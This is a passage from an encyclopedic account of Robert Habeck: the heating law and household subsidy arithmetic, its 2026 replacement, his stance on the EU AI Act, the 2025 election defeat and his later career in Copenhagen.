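The Bundestag passed the law on 8 September by 397 votes to 275, with five abstentions. Habeck said it would still save three quarters as much carbon dioxide as the original bill. The Christian Democrats and CSU objected that it saved little and still burdened people too much, and Dietmar Bartsch of the Left party called it a disaster in communication, climate policy and parliamentary procedure. Even Katharina Dröge, who led the Green group, admitted that the coalition had caused needless uncertainty. In May 2024 Habeck described the law as a test of how much climate protection society would accept, and said he had gone too far.

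### What it cost a household

The campaign was largely about money. Suppose a family owns a detached house with an old gas boiler and can replace it with a heat pump for €30,000 or a new gas boiler for €12,000. These round figures are illustrative, and real quotes varied widely.

The subsidy covered 30% of the cost of a heat pump for everyone. Owners who replaced an old boiler early could get another 20%, and owners with a household income of up to €40,000 could get a further 30%. The total could not exceed 70%, and only the first €30,000 of costs counted.

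| Choice | Price | Grant | Family pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump, income above €40,000 | €30,000 | €15,000 (50%) | €15,000 |
| Heat pump, income up to €40,000 | €30,000 | €21,000 (70%) | €9,000 |
| Gas boiler | €12,000 | None | €12,000 |

Without a grant, the heat pump costs €18,000 more than the boiler. With a grant, the better-off family pays €3,000 more than it would for the boiler, and the poorer family pays €3,000 less. If the house needs larger radiators and the bill comes to €40,000, the family pays the extra €10,000 itself, because the grant applies only to the first €30,000.

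Running costs depend mostly on the price of electricity. If the house needs 20,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, a boiler with 90% efficiency burns about 22,200 kilowatt-hours of gas, which costs roughly €2,670 at 12 cents each. A heat pump that produces three units of heat from one of electricity uses about 6,700 kilowatt-hours, which costs €2,000 at 30 cents each. The better-off family would recover its extra €3,000 in under five years with the grant, or in 27 years without it. If electricity costs 36 cents, the yearly saving shrinks to about €270 and the subsidised heat pump takes eleven years to pay off.

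So Habeck could fairly say that the subsidies answered much of the criticism. But he muddled the point in the Bundestag by insisting that the subsidy limit was €30,000 in some cases, not €15,000. The €30,000 was the limit on eligible costs, and the grant for a detached house could not exceed €21,000. The grants also came too late to stop a rush for fossil heating. Germans bought about 790,000 gas boilers in 2023, far more than the year before, and heat pump sales fell by almost half in 2024. Heat pump sales then recovered to 300,000 in 2025, half of all new heating systems, according to the industry association BWP's *Eckpunkte für ein Gebäudemodernisierungsgesetz* (2026).

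### What Merz's government did with it

Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in May 2025, had promised to abolish the heating law. His economy minister, Katherina Reiche, presented the replacement to the Bundestag in June 2026 as the end of a "policy of mistrust" towards homeowners (Reiche (2026), in *Rede der Bundesministerin für Wirtschaft und Energie, Katherina Reiche, zur Änderung des*). On 10 July the Bundestag passed the new law, which dropped the 65% rule, as Kraemer, Hansen and Murray reported for Reuters. This time the Left party asked the Constitutional Court to delay the vote, and the judges refused.

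The vote was 323 to 271, and the Bundesrat also approved the law (Carrilho, 2026, *Germany Approves Heating Law Reform Easing Renewable Energy Requirements*). The law took effect on 29 July (*Gebäudemodernisierungsgesetz tritt ab 29. Juli in Kraft*, 2026).

Owners may now install gas and oil boilers without waiting for a heating plan, but the boilers still have to burn a growing share of green fuel. The property owners' association Haus & Grund lists the required shares in *GModG* (2026): 10% from 2029, 15% from 2030, 30% from 2035 and 60% from 2040. Apart from the gentler start, these are the shares Habeck's coalition had set for boilers installed during the transition, and they now apply generally.

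It is as doubtful now as it was in 2023 that there will be enough green fuel. The think tank Agora Energiewende called the new law an "own goal" and warned that scarce green gas could become expensive for tenants, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany adopts new heating energy rules amid widespread criticism*. A Fraunhofer study estimates that a new gas boiler in a detached house would cost about €23,700 more than a heat pump between 2027 and 2045.

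The subsidies also survived in reduced form. Owners can still get a basic grant of up to 30%, but other parts have been smaller since 21 July 2026 (Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, 2026). *Sozialer, effizienter und fokussierter* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie, 2026) gives relief for the federal budget as one reason for the change.

### The AI Act

Artificial intelligence was a small part of Habeck's work, but his ministry helped shape Germany's position on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation of the technology. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct for foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many uses. They wanted binding law to cover applications, not the underlying technology. Volker Wissing, the Free Democrat digital minister, publicly argued for the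 same distinction.

Habeck's own remarks were more general. He told a podcast that too much regulation could leave Europe with "the best traffic regulations - but no traffic on the road", and called for rules based on risk (Qatar Tribune (2023)). Earlier that month, when the German company Aleph Alpha announced new funding, he had said that the best regulation would do Europe little good without European companies.

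Critics of the three governments' proposal, including AI researchers, argued in an open letter that voluntary codes were too weak for the most powerful models. The final act imposed binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act kept codes of practice as a way to show compliance.

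On a visit to the retailer Otto in Hamburg in August 2024, Habeck said the EU's AI law gave companies some assurance that the authorities would not suddenly ban a new model. He still feared that such rules could stifle ideas and business, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Habeck suggests that the EU's AI law ensures protection for businesses*.

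## Why did his bid for chancellor fail, and what has he done since?

When Habeck visited Otto in August 2024, the German economy was shrinking for a second year and his coalition was quarrelling over a budget it could not balance. He still faced both problems during the election campaign.

### The missing €60 billion

The German constitution's "debt brake" limits the federal government's new borrowing to 0.35% of GDP a year, adjusted for the economic cycle. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic. At the end of 2021 the government had €60 billion of unused emergency credit. The new coalition moved this credit to the climate fund, which Habeck intended to use for heat pumps, cleaner steelworks and much else.

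The Christian Democrats and the CSU sued, and on 15 November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer. The judges found that the coalition had not shown how the climate spending was connected to the pandemic. They also held that a government cannot save emergency credit for later years, and that parliament had changed the 2021 budget too late, in January 2022. The fund lost more than a quarter of what it was due to spend from 2024 to 2027.

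All three coalition parties had agreed to the transfer, and Lindner's finance ministry had prepared it, but Habeck's plans depended most on the money. In December his ministry ended the grants for electric cars with about a day's notice. The government also cut tax relief on farm diesel. In January 2024 angry farmers stopped Habeck from getting off a ferry at Schlüttsiel.

### Two years of contraction

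The first official estimates, which both sides used in the campaign, showed German output falling by 0.3% in 2023 and 0.2% in 2024. In 2025 the Federal Statistical Office revised the declines to 0.9% and 0.5%, so the contraction was worse than voters knew.

Habeck's opponents blamed him for closing the nuclear plants, for unsettling homeowners and builders with the heating law, and for trying to steer industry with subsidies. They also often replayed a September 2022 television interview in which he said that some shops might stop selling without necessarily becoming insolvent. He was talking about bakeries that could close for a while, but his clumsy answer convinced many people that he did not understand business.

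Economists mostly gave other reasons. Energy had become expensive after the loss of Russian gas, higher interest rates had hit construction, and Chinese manufacturers were competing in markets where German ones used to sell easily. Many also blamed the coalition's quarrels, because companies put off investment when they cannot tell what the rules will be. Habeck bears part of the responsibility for that, most clearly over the heating law. But in 2023 he proposed a subsidised electricity price for heavy industry, which Scholz and Lindner resisted, and the coalition settled for a cut in electricity tax.

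His industrial subsidies are easier to attribute to him:

| Project | Public support promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intel chip factory, Magdeburg | €9.9 billion | Intel postponed it in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025 |
| TSMC and partners, chip factory, Dresden | €5 billion | Construction began in August 2024 |
| Thyssenkrupp, hydrogen-ready steel plant, Duisburg | €2 billion | Under construction when Habeck left office |
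| Northvolt battery factory, Heide | About €900 million, plus a €600 million loan | Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025 |

Intel had promised about 3,000 permanent jobs, so the state would have paid about €3.3 million for each. Supporters said the subsidy was meant to secure the supply of chips. The Intel project became the best-known failure of Habeck's industrial policy, though Intel never received the subsidy. Northvolt, in his home state, was the costlier mistake because its loan had already been paid out.

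### The coalition breaks

By autumn 2024 the Greens were struggling too. They had fallen to 11.9% in June's European election and lost all their seats in the Brandenburg state parliament in September, after which both party leaders resigned. Baerbock had said in July that she would not run for chancellor again, and Habeck had no serious rival for the candidacy.

The coalition broke up over the 2025 budget. In late October Habeck proposed a debt-financed fund that would refund companies 10% of their investments. Lindner replied with a paper calling for tax cuts and a later climate target, which neither coalition partner could accept. On 4 November Habeck offered to use the money set aside for Intel to narrow the budget gap. Two days later Scholz asked Lindner to suspend the debt brake to pay for aid to Ukraine. Lindner refused, and Scholz dismissed him. Papers that emerged later that month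 showed Free Democrat officials had been planning their party's exit for weeks.

Habeck announced his candidacy on 8 November in a video filmed at a kitchen table. On 17 November delegates in Wiesbaden nominated him with about 96% of the vote. The Greens were then polling at little more than 10%, and many thought it presumptuous to run for chancellor with so little support. Scholz lost a vote of confidence in December, and the election followed on 23 February 2025.

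### A campaign about one man

The Greens built the campaign around Habeck. He visited voters at their kitchen tables, and his posters carried the slogan "Ein Mensch. Ein Wort.", roughly "a man of his word". In early January the party projected his portrait without a permit onto the Siegestor, a triumphal arch in Munich. He also published a short book, *Uphill From Here* (2025), in which he presents prosperity as a precondition of freedom and asks how Germany can renew its social market economy. The German title, *Den Bach rauf*, reverses an idiom for going down the drain.

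Habeck wanted to loosen the debt brake, borrow for railways, schools and power lines, lower the price of electricity, tax billionaires and spend 3.5% of GDP on defence, well above what Scholz or Merz would then commit to. But it was a smaller proposal that hurt him. In January he said that people should pay health insurance contributions on investment income as well as on wages. There is a fair argument for this, since a nurse pays on her whole salary while someone living on dividends may pay much less. But Habeck made much the same mistake as he had with the heating law. He gave no figure for a tax-free allowance, so his opponents could tell every small saver that he was after their money, and the Greens spent days explaining that they meant the wealthy.

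The heating law also became a campaign issue again. In an election factsheet, the environmental group BUND Naturschutz accused the conservatives and the Free Democrats of reviving the dispute to turn people against Habeck. The group sided with him, but the conservatives had made abolishing the law a campaign promise. The plagiarism allegations followed in February, and a Russian disinformation network spread invented stories about him.

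Habeck helped cause one controversy by filing a formal complaint over a picture that called him a "Schwachkopf", or idiot. It was one of several hundred complaints he had made over insults and threats. In November 2024 police in Bavaria searched the home of a man who had shared the picture. Prosecutors were also investigating the man over a separate post that used a Nazi image, but most people heard only about the insult. The case was awkward for Habeck because he had written a book about keeping public language open.

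### The result

The Greens won 11.6% of the vote and received about a million fewer votes than in 2021, despite a higher turnout. Habeck lost the constituency of Flensburg – Schleswig to the Christian Democrats and kept a seat in the Bundestag only through the party's state list.

Accounts differ on whether the Greens fell from 14.8% or 14.7%, because Berlin partly reran the 2021 election. The city had run the original vote so badly, with missing ballot papers and long queues, that the Constitutional Court ordered a new one in 455 polling districts. Turnout was low in the February 2024 rerun, and the Greens' national share fell by a few hundredths of a point, enough to round to 14.7% instead of 14.8%.

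The Greens did fairly well compared with their coalition partners. They lost about a fifth of their 2021 vote share, while the Social Democrats lost more than a third and the Free Democrats lost well over half and left parliament. Anyone who attributes the Greens' result to Habeck alone has to explain why their partners lost more.

### Where the voters went

Greens and commentators have offered several explanations for the defeat: anger about the heating law, Habeck's willingness to govern with Merz, and migration. The polling institute Infratest dimap estimated for the broadcaster ARD how voters had moved between the parties since 2021:

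| Other party | Greens' net gain or loss |
|---|---|
| The Left | −700,000 |
| Christian Democrats and CSU | −460,000 |
| BSW | −150,000 |
| AfD | −100,000 |
| Social Democrats | +100,000 |

BSW split from the Left party and combines left-wing economics with a restrictive line on migration. The estimates come from surveys and depend partly on people's memory of how they voted four years earlier, so only the large differences are meaningful.

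If the heating law had been the main cause, most of the lost voters should have gone to the conservatives or the AfD. About 40% of the losses to other parties went there. About half went to the Left, and hardly any of those voters switched because they opposed the heating law. The figures may still understate the damage, because comparing 2021 with 2025 misses people who warmed to Habeck during the gas crisis and then gave up on him. The Greens polled above 20% in the summer of 2022 and at about 14% by the autumn of 2023, after the dispute.

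Habeck's openness to the conservatives, like the timing, better fits the Greens' losses to the Left. On 29 January 2025, a week after a fatal knife attack in Aschaffenburg, Merz won a Bundestag vote on tighter migration rules with the support of the AfD. Habeck condemned this but would not rule out a coalition with Merz. A few days later he published his own ten-point security plan, which the Green youth wing objected to. The Left had polled at around 4% in early January but won 8.8% in the election, with its strongest support among the young. The Greens' share of voters under 25 fell from more than a fifth to about a tenth.

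The effects of the coalition question and migration cannot be separated in the data, since a voter who disliked Merz's vote probably disliked the idea of governing with him for the same reason. Rents, the Left's main issue, may have mattered as much as either. Habeck's appeal to the centre also won over few conservatives, and the CSU leader, Markus Söder, had ruled out governing with the Greens anyway.

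Habeck still came close to staying in government. BSW missed the 5% threshold by fewer than 10,000 votes. If it had entered parliament, Merz and the Social Democrats would have had no majority and would probably have needed the Greens.

The day after the election, Habeck said the offer had been excellent but the demand less so, and that he would not seek a leading post in the party. In March, Merz needed Green votes to change the constitution so that the state could borrow more for defence and infrastructure. In return, the Greens secured €100 billion for the climate fund, more than the court had removed from it after the conservatives' lawsuit.

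### Copenhagen and elsewhere

Habeck left the Bundestag on 1 September 2025, less than six months after the newly elected parliament first met. He told taz that he did not want to haunt its corridors like a ghost of his former self, and that he needed distance from German politics. In the same interview he attacked Söder and the Bundestag's president, Julia Klöckner, in terms that even some of his admirers found petty.

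He became a senior analyst at the Danish Institute for International Studies in Copenhagen, where he works on European defence and the security consequences of global warming. He also teaches at the Copenhagen Business School. According to his publisher's biography for Habeck and Paluch's *Die zweite Heimat der Störche* (2025), he was a visiting fellow at the University of Pennsylvania for 2025–26 and a guest professor at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and at Berkeley. The novel appeared in paperback in June 2025.

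In July 2026 the Danish investment company Urban Partners, which manages more than €25 billion, announced that Habeck would join it as a senior adviser on 1 August. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Robert Habeck wird Berater bei Investmentgesellschaft* (2026) reports that he was to help with research on cities and on how private capital can pay for affordable housing, and that the company hoped to expand its German business with him.

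One of its shareholders is the Viessmann Generations Group, the holding company of the family that sold its heat pump business to the American firm Carrier in 2023, at the height of the heating-law dispute. The holding company still owns a large stake in Carrier. Aurel Eschmann of LobbyControl, which campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, told the news agency dpa that people would now ask whether Habeck had promoted heat pumps purely out of conviction. He also objected that only wealthy companies can afford to hire former ministers for their knowledge and contacts (Knauth (2026), *Lobbycontrol kritisiert Habecks Wechsel in die Wirtschaft*).

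Urban Partners replied that Viessmann Generations was a minority shareholder, had no part in the appointment and would get no advice from Habeck. It declined to say whether he would lobby German ministries, which did not help him. Nobody has produced evidence that the post was a reward, and the coalition had agreed on the 65% rule before he became minister. Still, as the minister who had been responsible for that rule, he was careless to choose a company with a stake in a heat pump installer, 1Komma5°.

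Former ministers must report new jobs outside the public service for 18 months after leaving office, and the government can forbid a job that would harm the public interest. Habeck started his new job just under 15 months after he left office, so the rule applied to him. LobbyControl wants a three-year waiting period, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Wechsel zu Urban Partners*. That would have kept him from taking the job until May 2028.

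### The Arctic and the political centre

Habeck's new book, *Arctic Meltdown* (2026), appeared on 1 October. In it, he examines what the United States, Russia and China want from the Arctic as retreating ice makes sea routes and raw materials accessible. He covers the American claim to Greenland, Russia's military return to the north and China's "Polar Silk Road", and he proposes a European Arctic alliance. Jendrischik's review *Habecks „Arctic Meltdown“* (2026), on a German clean-energy site, describes how Habeck connects climate physics with Greenland's colonial history.

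He also argues for German rearmament, according to *Arctic Meltdown*, a newspaper article on the book in MOZ. His remarks on weapons for Ukraine in 2021 and the defence target in his campaign show that this view is not new. In a 2025 interview with the Danish newspaper Berlingske (*Samfund*), he warned that the rest of the world had become indifferent to Europe. At Harvard he discussed energy independence as perhaps the fastest route to climate progress (Schnalke, in *Europe's Geopolitical Awakening*), an argument that may appeal to people whom climate policy alone does not.

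On 27 September 2026 Habeck spent an hour as the only guest on Caren Miosga's talk show on ARD. Jendrischik (2026) noted in *Habeck bei Miosga* that he kept returning to the "crazy heat pump" after saying he no longer wanted to talk about it. He mainly discussed why fringe parties are growing across Europe. He argued that Western democracies had promised people they would be better off, and that this promise fails when economies stagnate. In his account, many people who are still comfortable fear they will not be in three or five years. Disputes over pensions, taxes and heating trigger their anger, but settling any one of them would not end it.

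Habeck accused the parties of the centre, including his own, of talking only about what they want to protect. The populist right's plans, such as leaving the euro, might be economically wrong, he said, "but that is a plan". Jendrischik replies that the centre does have a plan but has failed to let people share in the gains, and he mentions a per-head climate payment that the state never made. Habeck's coalition promised that payment in 2021, so the criticism also applies to him.

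In an October interview with Frank, in *Robert Habeck in Köln*, he also conceded that the coalition's fuel discount, a temporary tax cut on petrol and diesel in 2022, was a mistake. He does not plan to found a new party or return to politics, according to Zörner (2026), in *Nordpol-Habeck hat keine politischen Ambitionen, aber viel zu sagen*.
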